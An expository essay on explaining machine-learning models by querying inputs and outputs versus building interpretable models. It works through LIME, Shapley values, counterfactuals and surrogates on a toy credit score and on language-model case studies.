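# Explaining AI models from inputs and outputs alone, or building them to be interpretable

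## What it means to explain a model, and what an investigator may see

A machine-learning model is a computer program that turns inputs into outputs by a calculation whose details come largely from data. *Solving the Black Box Problem* (Zednik, 2019) gives the example of a loan model that receives an applicant's income, date of birth and home address and returns a number, such as 0.794, which bank staff read as a fairly high financial risk. Programmers chose the general form of the calculation, and a training procedure then adjusted the numbers inside it to fit the records of earlier borrowers, so nobody wrote the rule that gives this applicant 0.794. Explaining the model means working out something about that rule. Researchers disagree about whether to do this by studying the model's behaviour, by examining its internal workings, or by building a more readable model in the first place.

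A model's *architecture* is the form of its calculation. A decision tree, for example, applies a chain of yes-or-no tests to the input. A linear model multiplies each input by a number and adds up the results. A neural network passes the input through many layers of such sums, with a simple non-linear step between them. The transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, is a kind of neural network. Training sets the numbers used in the calculation, which are called *weights*. Two banks can use the same architecture and still have quite different models, because each trained its model on data from its own customers.

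An investigator can have a model's weights and still not understand them. A single prediction from a neural network can involve millions of multiplications, as Molnar points out in *Methods Overview*, a textbook chapter on interpretability methods. Zednik observes that developers are often the first to ask for an explanation, even though they typically have access to every weight.

### Function, mechanism and history

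Someone who asks for an explanation of a model may want to know its *function* (which output goes with which input), its *mechanism* (the intermediate steps between input and output), or its *history* (why training produced this function and not some other).

*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) retells a case that shows the difference between a model's function, its mechanism and its history. A model that predicted patients' risk of dying from pneumonia gave patients with asthma a lower risk. This is a fact about the function, and anyone who can run the model can check it by editing a patient's record and running it again. The weights that produce the effect are part of the mechanism. The history is that hospitals treated asthmatic patients more aggressively, so fewer of them died, and the training records carried that pattern. A hospital that wanted to use the model to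 decide whom to treat first would need the history most, but neither the model's outputs nor its weights contain it.

Some researchers think training is the best place to look for understanding. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, point out that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects. Students can understand those lines far better than anyone understands the finished network. But understanding the training procedure in general would not have shown the hospital what its model had learned about asthma patients.

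The difference between function and mechanism is easiest to see in a very small model. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add two numbers modulo 59, which means adding them and keeping the remainder after dividing by 59, as a clock face does with 12. The function is a table with 59 × 59 = 3,481 rows, and an investigator could query every one of them. If two networks answer every sum correctly, their tables are identical, but their mechanisms can still differ. One network in the study places each number at an angle on a circle, adds the two angles and reads off the sum (the "clock"). Another, whose attention step the researchers held constant, takes the midpoint between the two points on the circle and works out which slice of the disc it falls in (the "pizza").

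The clock and pizza networks produce different raw scores. Each network scores every candidate answer *c* and outputs the highest-scoring one. In the idealised clock, the score is cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), where *w* is a fixed angular step. The pizza's score is the same expression multiplied by |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)|. At the right answer the first cosine equals 1, so the clock's score is always 1, while the pizza's varies with the gap between *a* and *b*. An investigator who sees only the winning answer cannot tell the two networks apart. Seeing the scores provides a clue, but recognising it takes some idea of both mechanisms. Zhong and colleagues also used the networks' gradients (the rates at which a score changes as internal values change) and their learned representations of the numbers, neither of which a query returns.

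A claim to have found how a model works has to state the level of detail at which it holds. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that the clock and the pizza are two versions of one procedure. In their account, each neuron responds to a group of possible answers, and the network finds the answer where the groups overlap. The arithmetic resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, by which a whole number from 0 to 90 that leaves remainder 3 on division by 7 and remainder 10 on division by 13 must be 10. It may well be correct to describe the clock and the pizza both as two mechanisms and as one procedure, just as two programs can carry out the same search with different data structures.

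### Degrees of access

A *query* is one run of a model on a chosen input, with the output recorded. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) sorts investigators' access by what it provides beyond queries.

| Access | What the investigator gets | What it allows, for example |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Outputs for chosen inputs | Test sets; hunting by hand for inputs that cause failures |
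| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as output probabilities | Searches for failures guided by those probabilities |
| White-box | Weights, gradients, activations (the intermediate values on a given input), and the ability to train the model further | Tracing mechanisms; bringing out dormant abilities by further training |
| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, documentation, the developer's own test results | Tracing a fault to the data |

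The pneumonia case needed the last row. The first two rows are not always easy to tell apart. The loan model's 0.794 is its output, but when a language model returns text, the probability of that text is extra information, which *Statistical Methods in Generative AI* (2025) classes as grey-box. Language models also usually generate text partly at random, so the function maps inputs to probabilities, and a single query returns only one sample.

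Many outside investigators have only black-box access. The companies that own the most powerful generative models run them on their own machines and let others only query them, according to *Statistical Methods in Generative AI*. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, report that most third-party assessments rely on public information and publicly accessible products. Evaluators who get access before a release are often limited to queries too, sometimes with the model's written reasoning added, and have little time. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, mention two organisations that had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the weakest form of access to a trained model and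 the least an auditor should have. Black-box access does give investigators facts about how the model behaves, in the form of recorded outputs, but the conclusions they infer from a few thousand outputs may be wrong.

"Black box" has a second sense. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (Davies and Khakzar, 2024) uses it for any model whose operations people cannot interpret by inspecting it, even with access to every weight. Nearly all neural networks are black boxes in that sense. From here on, the term refers only to access. A black-box method uses only queries, even if the weights are available, and a white-box method uses weights, activations or gradients.

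The term *model-agnostic* causes similar trouble. Molnar uses it for methods that ignore what is inside the model, which makes it a synonym of black-box. A reader commenting on Rumbelow's essay *a case for model agnostic interpretability* objects that a method could look inside models and still work across architectures. The objection seems logically right, whether or not good methods of this kind exist. So "model-agnostic" here means applicable to any architecture, regardless of how much access a method has to the model's internals.

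### Kinds of explanation

A *post-hoc* explanation is produced after training, for a model that wasn't built to provide one. It may be based on the model's responses to queries or on its internals. A model is *interpretable by design* when its builders constrained its form or training so that people can read specified parts of its computation. Examples include short lists of rules and models that add up one curve per input. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test for this kind of interpretability. The model must use the readable parts to compute its output, so that changing them changes the output. A caption that a second program writes about the model would fail this test.

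The categories overlap slightly. Molnar gives the example of a linear model, one of the plainest cases of interpretable design. Multiplying an input by its coefficient and subtracting the average effect gives that input's Shapley value, and computing Shapley values usually counts as a post-hoc method.

Explanations also differ in scope. A *local* explanation concerns one output, such as why this applicant got 0.794, while a *global* explanation concerns the whole model. A reader of Rumbelow's essay imagines an image classifier that recognises dolphins by the blue background when they are in water and by their shape when they are not. Local explanations of a hundred photographs taken at sea would all correctly point to the background, but they would not show that the classifier also uses shape. Lipton similarly warns that moving one pixel may produce a very different saliency map, a picture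 that highlights the pixels to which an output is most sensitive. Queries can produce either kind of explanation. Methods such as LIME and Shapley values give each input a share in one output, whereas shuffling one column of a whole dataset and measuring how much the model's error rises gives a global result.

### What "interpretable" means

Lipton wrote the *Mythos* because researchers kept calling models interpretable without agreeing on what that meant, and he found several meanings. A model is *simulatable* if a person can work through every step from the input and the weights in a reasonable time. It is *decomposable* if each input, weight and step has an intuitive meaning, as when a branch of a decision tree covers patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150. *Algorithmic transparency* is a property of the training procedure. For example, one can prove that training a linear model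 arrives at a single solution, but one generally can't prove this for deep networks.

A model can have one of these properties without the others. A decision tree with ten thousand branches may be decomposable, but no one could simulate it. A linear model remains algorithmically transparent even when its inputs have been processed so heavily that they mean nothing to a reader. Lipton concludes that linear models, rule systems and trees are not inherently interpretable, and that a compact neural network can be more transparent than an unwieldy list of rules. Readable weights can also be misleading. In a model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the inputs also include signs of old age or weak immunity.

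Lipton distinguishes all of this from post-hoc interpretability, which covers explanations in words, pictures, local approximations and comparisons with similar cases. People are interpretable only in this post-hoc sense, since they can give reasons for what they do but nobody can step through the workings of a brain. He notes that crediting hiring and admissions decisions to "leadership" or "originality" has often hidden discrimination. Explanations of models can mislead in the same way if their makers tune them to satisfy an audience. Lipton advises that any claim about interpretability should first define the term.

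Here, "interpretable" on its own means simulatable or decomposable, with the readable parts specified. Post-hoc explanations are judged instead by their *faithfulness*, which is how well they match what the model does when its inputs or parts change. In *Interpretable machine learning*, Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019) describe a similar standard, "descriptive accuracy", which they distinguish from predictive accuracy, the model's fit to the world. An explanation can therefore be faithful even if the model is bad. Murdoch and colleagues also say an interpretation should give some insight to a particular audience. A doctor with one patient will want different insight from an engineer checking a classifier for racial bias.

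### The claim about queries

Rumbelow argues for black-box methods because they are so general. They consist of changing the input and watching the output, so they apply to anything that has both, including a set of water-filled pipes or a person in a box with instructions. Rumbelow worries that dangerous AI may come with a new architecture to which today's white-box tools do not transfer.

The claim has a weak form and a strong form. The weak form is that an investigator can vary the inputs to a model of any architecture. Only a model whose inputs nobody can vary or whose outputs nobody can record would be a counterexample. Particular methods may not work on every model, and Rumbelow concedes that some need a searchable input space, but this limits only those methods.

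The strong form is the claim that input changes can *explain* a model of any architecture, and that knowing the architecture only narrows the hypotheses one has to test. This claims much more than the weak form, since a method can apply to every model and explain very little. Whether the strong form holds also depends on what "explain" covers. Queries are plainly enough to explain the function of a network that adds modulo 59. If explaining includes the mechanism, two models that agree on every query but work differently would count against the strong form. So would a function too large to determine with any feasible number of queries, and Casper and colleagues argue that AI systems accept so many possible inputs that evaluators must guess which ones matter. Query-based explanations that turned out to be false of the model would also count against it, as would direct comparisons in which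 investigators with white-box access kept finding faults that those without it missed.

The remark about architecture needs evidence of its own. The essay *Gears vs Behavior* describes a box with a crank that people have only turned by hand. Their records do not cover what happens when someone attaches a motor, but a person who can see the gears can work it out. The example is a good argument for looking inside, but it does not settle what knowing the architecture alone would add, because the gears are the insides of one particular machine and so are more like weights than like an architecture. Saying that architecture "only narrows the hypotheses" may also understate its value. Another reader of Rumbelow's essay remarks that one can treat any model as a Turing machine, the most general kind of computer in theory, and that it is then very hard to say anything useful about it. If an investigator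 learns little from queries until the possibilities are narrowed, then narrowing them is a large part of explaining the model.

There are three competing views on how to understand a model. Advocates of queries hold that an investigator can explain a model of any architecture by changing its inputs and watching its outputs. Advocates of interpretable design hold that, at least where the stakes are high, people should build models they can read instead of trying to explain unreadable ones afterwards. Advocates of looking inside hold that an investigator has to study a trained model's weights and activations to learn how it works, and often to learn what it will do.

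## The case for explaining any model by changing its inputs

Developers usually choose a model for its performance, and the best performer may be one whose workings nobody can read. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning*, argue that such a model can still be explained if explaining it is a separate job from building it. Developers can then use whatever model suits the task, and an investigator can explain it afterwards with black-box methods.

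Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that judges whether a sentence is favourable. They argue that the vocabulary alone is too large for a few rules or a small decision tree to handle accurately, and the model must also handle combinations of words, such as negations. Images and sound are harder still. People can take in only so much at once, so a model they can grasp as a whole must be simple. Ribeiro and colleagues accept that on some tasks a readable model is just as accurate and may be the better choice.

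Keeping prediction and explanation separate also lets the investigator choose the form of the explanation, whereas a model with a built-in explanation gives everyone the same one. A developer hunting for a bug may want the evidence against a prediction, while a customer may want to know what would have changed it. People also differ in how much detail they will tolerate. Ribeiro and colleagues mention one user who found 41 rules overwhelming and another who patiently worked through 29,050.

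The explanation can use different terms from the model. Many language models turn each word into an embedding, a long list of numbers that means nothing to a reader. Even a simple linear model would be unreadable if its inputs were embeddings. But an investigator can delete a word, query the model again, and report that word's effect on the output without knowing how the model encodes words.

Explaining models by changing their inputs makes it possible to compare models that have little in common. Ribeiro and colleagues explain how two classifiers classify the sentence "This is not bad." One uses single words, and the other is a neural network that uses an embedding of the whole sentence. For both, the explanation is a bar chart of weights on the words. The neural network's chart gives positive weight to both "not" and "bad", because the two words together produce a favourable classification.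 If a company replaces one classifier with the other, its staff don't have to learn a new kind of explanation.

Such comparisons can reveal faults that accuracy scores miss. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) describes two classifiers that sort messages into those about Christianity and those about atheism. The one that scored higher on the test data was much worse, but this was easy to see only from the words it based its decisions on. The paper also mentions a medical dataset in which patients' ID numbers happened to predict the diagnosis. A model trained on it would look accurate until it was used on new patients, but an explanation that listed the ID number as a reason would expose the problem immediately.

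Another argument for black-box methods is that they would still run if dangerous AI used a new architecture to which white-box methods did not transfer. How much this matters depends on how likely such a change is and how hard it would be to adapt white-box methods, and nobody knows either with much confidence. The argument seems strong enough to justify some work on black-box methods, though white-box methods that worked across architectures would weaken it.

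Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that black-box explanation has drawbacks. A flexible model may use the same input differently in different cases, so explanations of single outputs can seem to contradict one another. Some laws may demand an exact account of a decision, which an approximation cannot provide. Black-box explanations are also harder to act on, because someone who finds a bad pattern usually has to change the data or the inputs and retrain the model, instead of editing a bad rule as they might in a readable model.

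### Trust as a question about behaviour

Shen (2022), in *Trust in AI*, goes further, claiming that being able to run a model at will is both necessary and sufficient for deciding whether to trust it, and that interpretability is neither. Shen points out that doctors rely on electrocardiogram machines without knowing how the machines work, and that patients with a new pacemaker check their pulse by hand at first and gradually stop.

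Shen uses the term "contract" for what people trust a model to do. A contract specifies the inputs the model will receive, the tasks that measure its behaviour on them, and a rule for what counts as success. A bank's contract might require its loan model to be equally accurate for older and younger applicants. The model is trustworthy under that contract to the extent that the evidence makes success likely. Since every part of the contract concerns behaviour, anyone who can run the model on any input can measure everything the contract mentions through queries alone.

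Shen argues that queries are also necessary by comparing models with software. A programmer can trust a very short program after reading it, but engineers test longer ones even after reading the code carefully. Similarly, doctors want trials of a drug even when they have a good theory of how it works. Shen allows that knowledge of the internals can be enough for a simple model and a simple contract. So the claim is a practical one about complicated models, and it seems right.

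The claim that queries are sufficient follows almost directly from Shen's definitions, so it will persuade only those who accept them. Someone may want a model to refuse the right loans for the right reasons, and a contract about behaviour may leave out the reasons. Shen answers that people should work harder to state such wishes as measurable tasks.

Shen also concedes that "sufficient" means sufficient in principle, and that enormous effort may be necessary in practice. The bank often cannot get a good sample of future applicants before it starts using the model, so it has to infer from tests on other people how the model will treat them. Other evidence can then save a lot of work. Shen's example is an image classifier that recognises chocolate sauce by the spoons in the picture. Anyone who learns this can predict, without collecting more pictures, that the classifier will fail on sauce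 without spoons. Knowing the architecture can also help. For some neural networks, one can prove that reordering the inputs never changes the output, whereas an investigator limited to queries could rarely test every order.

### A table of every input and output

A more general argument for queries doesn't depend on any definition of trust. Suppose a model is deterministic, meaning it always gives the same output for the same input. Shen notes that a model that uses random numbers also counts as deterministic if the seed of its random number generator is treated as part of the input. Now imagine a table that lists every possible input with its output.

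This table would settle every question about what the model does. It would show whether the loan model ever refuses someone who earns £60,000, and whether changing only an applicant's date of birth ever changes the decision. The model's weights would reveal nothing more about its behaviour, because two models with the same table behave identically. The argument applies equally to a decision tree, a transformer or an architecture nobody has invented yet.

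In practice, hardly anyone can fill in the table. Even for black-and-white images of 10 by 10 pixels, it would have 2<sup>100</sup> rows, or about 10<sup>30</sup>, and it is hard to know how much an investigator can conclude from a small part of it. Companies that sell access to language models don't generally let users control every source of randomness, so outsiders would have to estimate a table of probabilities. Even the complete table wouldn't show which mechanism produced the outputs, as with the clock and pizza networks, which add numbers in different ways.

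A table with 10<sup>30</sup> rows would also be too long to help anyone understand the model. People need a summary, and each of the methods that follow makes one by reducing some rows of the table to a few numbers, a curve or a sentence.

With a very small model, we can see exactly what each method does. Let the model be *f* = 2*a* + *bc*, where each input is 0 or 1. It could be a crude credit score that gives an applicant two points for owning a home (*a*) and one point for having both a job (*b*) and a bank account (*c*). Its full table of inputs and outputs has eight rows.

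| *a* | *b* | *c* | *f* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

Take an applicant who has all three, and whose score is therefore 3. The investigator wants to know how much each input contributed.

### Occlusion

The simplest method, *occlusion*, removes one part of the input at a time and records how much the output falls. Most models can't run with an input missing, so the investigator has to replace it with a stand-in, called the *baseline*. For a photograph, this might be a grey patch over part of the picture. The investigator moves the patch around and records how far the score for "dog" drops each time, which gives a map of the regions that matter. Any deliberate change to an input, such as covering a patch or deleting a word, is a *perturbation*.

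We set the baseline to 0 for every input to the credit score. Removing *a* lowers the score from 3 to 1, so *a* gets 2. Removing either *b* or *c* alone lowers it to 2, so each gets 1. These three numbers are *feature attributions*, scores for how much each part of the input contributed to the output.

The attributions add up to 4, but the score is 3. The applicant gets one point for having both a job and a bank account, and removing either one loses the point, so occlusion counts it twice. Occlusion can also miss a contribution. Suppose the third point required a job *or* a bank account. This applicant has both, so removing either one would change nothing, and occlusion would give 0 to each. Each number would still be the correct effect of changing one input, but the numbers would not be shares of the total.

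### LIME

Occlusion only looks at inputs with one part missing. LIME (short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced, also uses inputs with several parts missing. It fits a *surrogate model*, a simple model that imitates the complex one, to the outputs near the input in question. The procedure has four steps:

1. Divide the input into parts that a person can recognise, such as words or patches of an image. Describe each altered version of the input by a row of ones and zeros, where 1 means that a part is present.
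2. Create many altered versions by removing random selections of parts, and query the model on each.
3. Give each version a weight according to how close it is to the original.
4. Fit a simple model to the outputs, so that errors on close versions count for more than errors on distant ones.

In symbols, the explanation of an input *x* is

ξ(*x*) = argmin<sub>*g* ∈ *G*</sub> [ *L*(*f*, *g*, π<sub>*x*</sub>) + Ω(*g*) ].

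Here *f* is the model to explain and *G* is the family of simple models allowed as explanations. "Argmin" means the *g* that makes the bracket as small as possible. The term *L* measures how badly *g* imitates *f* near *x*, and Ω(*g*) is a penalty for complexity. Ribeiro and colleagues mostly use linear models for *g*, with the error

*L* = Σ π<sub>*x*</sub>(*z*) (*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*′))², where π<sub>*x*</sub>(*z*) = exp(−*D*(*x*, *z*)²/σ²).

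The sum runs over the altered inputs *z*, and *z*′ is the row of ones and zeros that describes *z*. The weight π<sub>*x*</sub>(*z*) shrinks as the distance *D* from the original grows, and σ sets how fast. The penalty Ω is infinite for any *g* that gives weight to more than *K* parts, which keeps the explanation short. Finding an exact solution would take too long, so LIME first picks *K* parts with a standard statistical procedure and then fits their weights.

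The credit score has only eight possible rows, so the investigator can use all of them instead of a random sample. Suppose each missing input halves a row's weight, which happens when σ is about 1.2 and *D* is straight-line distance. The best linear fit is then roughly *g* = −0.44 + 2*a* + 0.67*b* + 0.67*c*. It gives this applicant 2.89, slightly less than the true score of 3, because no weighted sum can reproduce the product *bc*.

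The weights on *b* and *c* depend on σ. If all eight rows count equally, both weights are 0.5. If only rows very close to the applicant matter, both approach 1, the value obtained by occlusion. So LIME could give a job any importance between 0.5 and 1, depending on how large a neighbourhood the investigator wants the explanation to cover. It is reasonable to let the investigator choose this size, but someone who sees only the final weights may not realise that they depend on a choice.

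Ribeiro and colleagues point out two more limits. First, an explanation in terms of the chosen parts may not capture what the model does. For example, switching patches of a photograph on and off will not reveal that a classifier labels it "retro" because of its sepia tint. Second, the model may be too irregular for a linear fit even close to the input. They suggest measuring how well the fit matches the model on the altered inputs and showing users the result so they can discount a poor explanation.

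### Shapley values

In LIME, the investigator chooses the weights by judgement. Game theory offers a way to settle the choice. In the early 1950s, Lloyd Shapley worked out how to divide a group's winnings among its members when some members are worth more in combination. To apply his idea to a model, the investigator treats the inputs as the members and the output as the winnings. Starting from the baseline, the investigator adds the inputs one at a time and records how much each addition changes the output. Because the result may depend on the order, the investigator repeats this for every possible order. An input's *Shapley value* is the average change it produces across all the orders.

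The three inputs of the credit score can be added in six orders. Adding *a* always raises the score by 2, so its Shapley value is 2. Adding *b* raises the score by 1 if *c* has already been added and by 0 otherwise. Since *c* comes before *b* in three of the six orders, the Shapley value of *b* is 0.5, and *c* has the same value by symmetry. The three values add up to the applicant's score of 3.

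The usual formula groups together the orders in which the same inputs come before input *i*:

φ<sub>*i*</sub> = Σ<sub>*S*</sub> [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *f*(*S* with *i*) − *f*(*S*) ].

Here *n* is the number of inputs, *S* runs over every set of inputs that leaves out *i*, |*S*| is the size of the set, and *f*(*S*) is the output when only the inputs in *S* keep their actual values. The first bracket is the fraction of orders in which exactly the inputs in *S* come before *i*. Adding *b* to the empty set (a fraction of 1/3) or to {*a*} (1/6) does not change the score. Adding it to {*c*} (1/6) or to {*a*, *c*} (1/3) raises the score by 1, so the total for *b* is 1/6 + 1/3 = 0.5.

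Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, give the main theoretical argument for Shapley values. They consider all methods that explain an output as a sum of contributions from the inputs, including LIME with linear models, and require three properties. *Local accuracy* means that the contributions and the output at the baseline add up to the actual output. *Missingness* means that an absent input contributes zero. *Consistency* means that if an input makes at least as much difference in one model as in another, whatever the other inputs are, its contribution is at least as large in the first model as in the second. Lundberg and Lee prove that only Shapley values have all three properties.

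They also show which choices in LIME produce Shapley values. The penalty Ω has to be zero, and an altered input with *s* of its *n* parts present needs the weight

(*n* − 1) / [ C(*n*, *s*) × *s* × (*n* − *s*) ],

where C(*n*, *s*) is the number of ways to choose *s* parts out of *n*. The weight is infinite when all the parts are present or all are absent, which forces the fit to be exact in those two cases. For the credit score, the other six rows all have the same weight, and the fit is *g* = 2*a* + 0.5*b* + 0.5*c*. Lundberg and Lee call the resulting method Kernel SHAP. It needs fewer queries than averaging over randomly chosen orders to reach similar accuracy.

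The proof of uniqueness applies only after the investigator has decided what it means for an input to be absent. If the baseline were an applicant who has a job but no home or bank account, the Shapley values would be 2 for *a*, 0 for *b* and 1 for *c*, which also add up to 3. The first set of values explains how the applicant differs from someone with nothing, and the second explains how they differ from someone with only a job. Instead of using a single baseline, Lundberg and Lee average the model's output over plausible values of the absent inputs, which they usually draw from the data as if the inputs were unrelated to one another. A careless choice of how to represent absent inputs can produce a false explanation of the model.

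### Counterfactual explanations

An applicant who has been refused a loan may have little use for a list of each input's contribution. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, propose telling them what would have changed the decision. In their example, a bank tells an applicant that it refused the loan because their income was £30,000, and that it would have approved it if their income had been £45,000. A counterfactual explanation states the actual result and gives different values for some inputs that would have changed that result if everything else had stayed the same.

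An investigator can find a counterfactual just by querying the model. The investigator alters the applicant's record, runs the model, and looks for the smallest alteration that changes the decision. Suppose a bank approves anyone with a credit score of at least 2. An applicant with a home, a job and a bank account would still get the loan without the job or without the bank account, but not without the home. So the closest counterfactual changes only the home.

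Several counterfactuals may be equally good. Suppose another bank accepts any score of at least 1 and refuses an applicant who has only a bank account. Getting either a home or a job would change the decision. Each changes only one input, but a job is probably much easier to get. Wachter and colleagues therefore recommend giving people several different counterfactuals and considering which facts a person can change. Some facts also change together. Someone whose income rises by half has often changed jobs, so a realistic counterfactual may need to change both.

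Wachter and colleagues wrote with European data-protection law in mind. They wanted explanations that help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a better one next time, and they argued that such explanations don't need to describe the model's internal logic. That logic would mean little to most people, and companies have reasons to keep it secret. A counterfactual describes how the decision depends on facts about the applicant. It is the clearest case of an explanation that requires only queries to the model, because one more query can check it.

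### Global surrogates and partial dependence

The methods described so far explain one output at a time. To describe the whole model, an investigator can fit a *global surrogate*, a simple model trained to predict the complex model's outputs on a large set of inputs. Because the surrogate is trained on those outputs rather than on the correct answers, it copies the complex model's mistakes too. The investigator then tests how often the two models agree on new inputs.

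For the credit score, the best linear surrogate over all eight rows is −0.25 + 2*a* + 0.5*b* + 0.5*c*. It is wrong by 0.25 on every row, yet it accounts for about 95% of the variation in the scores. A small decision tree with six endpoints would reproduce the score exactly, because a tree can limit the bank account check to cases where there is a job. The quality of a surrogate therefore depends on whether its form suits the model, and an investigator who doesn't know which form does has to try several.

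Opinions differ on how useful global surrogates are for larger models. Ribeiro and colleagues say these surrogates are often too complicated to read or too simple to represent the model, so LIME approximates the model only near one input. In *Explaining Explanations in AI*, Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2018) see simplified models as useful for teaching trained professionals to predict what a complex system will decide and how it might break, but note that all such models are wrong in some respect. A surrogate that accounts for 95% of a lending model's behaviour could be very useful for training loan officers but of no use to an applicant in the other 5%.

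*Partial dependence* describes the average effect of one input. The investigator takes real records, sets the chosen input to the same value in all of them, queries the model, and averages the outputs. Repeating this for other values gives a curve. For a loan model, the curve might show the average risk score if every applicant earned £20,000, £30,000, and so on.

If the data contain each row of the credit score equally often, setting *b* to 0 everywhere gives an average of 1, and setting it to 1 gives 1.5. The curve for having a job therefore rises by 0.5, even though a job adds either 0 or 1 to each applicant's score. Plotting a separate line for each applicant would show the two groups. The curve also depends on the data. If nine in ten applicants had a bank account, the same model's curve would rise by 0.9. Changing one input while leaving the rest alone can also create impossible applicants,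 such as a 20-year-old with 30 years of work experience.

### The same steps with text

To apply these methods to a language model, an investigator treats words, sentences or whole passages of the prompt as the inputs, and removes them by deleting or replacing the text. The investigator also needs a number to measure how much the output changes. A model that returns a score already provides one. For a model that writes text, an investigator with grey-box access can measure how likely the model is to give its original response after part of the prompt is removed. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) uses this kind of measure to rate each token (a word or piece of a word) by how much its presence raises the probability of the response.

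In *Shapley in Context*, Chen and Guo (2026) apply Shapley values to FinBERT, a language model that rates the tone of financial text from −1 (negative) to 1 (positive). FinBERT rates a statement that a company reported strong earnings for this quarter at about 0.94. To make a baseline sentence, they remove "strong", replace "earnings" with "financial statement", and change "for this quarter" to "for this year". FinBERT rates the baseline at about −0.04. They then try the combinations of original and replacement phrases, as with the credit score. The Shapley values are 0.95 for "strong", 0.05 for "earnings" and −0.02 for "for this quarter". They add up to 0.98, the difference between the two sentences' ratings.

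Giving each word a single score works less well when words depend on one another. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "Her acting never fails to impress", where ordinary attribution methods give positive scores to "never" and "fails" separately and miss the double negative. The paper's method, also called SPEX, fits a surrogate that also has terms for combinations of words. To find the important combinations without trying them all, it assumes that only a few matter, and it can fail when this is untrue.

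Kang and colleagues used SPEX to investigate a mistake by OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. The prompt was a variant of the trolley problem, an ethical puzzle in which pulling a lever diverts a runaway trolley away from five people. In this variant the trolley is already heading away from them, so there is no reason to pull the lever. When asked whether the statement that one should not pull it was true or false, the model answered "false" 92.1% of the time. Shapley values attributed most of the error to the two appearances of the word "trolley". SPEX found that these two words together with "pulling" and "lever" pushed the model towards the wrong answer. Kang and colleagues suggest that the model had learned the original puzzle too well. An investigator could test this with more queries, for instance by telling the same story without the familiar words.

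Investigators can also use these methods to compare models, as advocates of black-box explanation hoped. In *A Regression Framework for Understanding Prompt Component Impact on LLM Performance*, Lauziere, Daugherty and Kushner (2026) asked two models, Mistral-7B and GPT-OSS-20B, to complete "3+2=". They placed one of seven instructions, or none, before the question, along with any subset of ten worked examples, five of which were wrong. This gave 8 × 2<sup>10</sup> = 8,192 prompts. They ran both models on every prompt, recorded the probability of the answer "5", and fitted a linear model to show how much each piece of text raised or lowered that probability.

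The linear fits accounted for 72% of the variation in Mistral's results and 76% in GPT-OSS's, and their weights agreed closely with Shapley values. All five wrong examples made both models less likely to answer correctly. The instruction "Pretend you're a math expert" slightly helped Mistral but hurt GPT-OSS about as much as "Ignore what I say next" did. Few people would have guessed this from reading the prompts, and Lauziere and colleagues found it without looking at either model's weights. They used the probability of the answer, but note that an investigator could instead ask a closed model the same question repeatedly and count the correct answers.

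Another option for closed models is to train a surrogate. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) describes a smaller transformer trained to judge how well a response's sentences fit a prompt's sentences. An investigator can then use the surrogate to find which prompt sentences most influenced part of a response, without querying the original model again. The explanation is of the surrogate, and it applies to the original only as far as the surrogate imitates it well.

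Deleting text from a prompt and reading the answers is sometimes enough to explain a model's answer. In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) asked Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 how many hours two people need to finish a 360-piece jigsaw if one places 4 pieces a minute and the other places half as many. The correct answer is 1. The prompt also told the model to give a smaller number than the calculation suggested, but the model answered 1 in all five trials.

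Zeng and colleagues then removed three parts of the prompt, one at a time, and ran five trials without each. Without the request for an answer in hours, all five answers changed, mostly to 60. Without the instruction to give a smaller number, none changed. Yet when they asked the model which part had mattered most, it picked that instruction. The case shows that a few queries can correct a model's account of its own behaviour, but not how often such accounts are wrong, because the researchers chose it to illustrate a failure.

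The third part they removed was the size of the jigsaw and the two speeds. Only one answer in five changed, although nobody can solve the problem without these numbers. When they were missing, the model gave a small, ordinary number of hours, usually 1. The low score correctly measures the effect of removing the numbers, but the model probably did use them when they were there.

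## The case for building models that people can read

As the jigsaw puzzle showed, a query can measure an effect correctly and still leave someone with a wrong idea of how the model reached its answer. People who could read the calculation itself would not have this problem. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) argues that decisions such as those about bail and medical treatment call for models that people can read. In her view, an explanation simpler than the model has to be wrong somewhere, and a wrong explanation is dangerous when a lot depends on the decision. She adds that this risk is rarely necessary, because a model people can read is usually about as accurate as one they can't.

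### Why an explanation must be wrong somewhere

Rudin uses "explanation" to mean a second model that imitates most of the original model's behaviour, such as a global surrogate. If the second model gave the same output as the original for every input, nobody would need the original. So if the original really is too complicated to read, any readable surrogate must differ from it on some inputs.

This argument is sound for surrogates, but it applies to fewer kinds of explanation than Rudin suggests. A counterfactual explanation of a refused loan is true if the model approves the edited record. It isn't an approximation, and it implies nothing about other applicants. Once the investigator has chosen a baseline, Shapley values are also exact answers to a narrow question.

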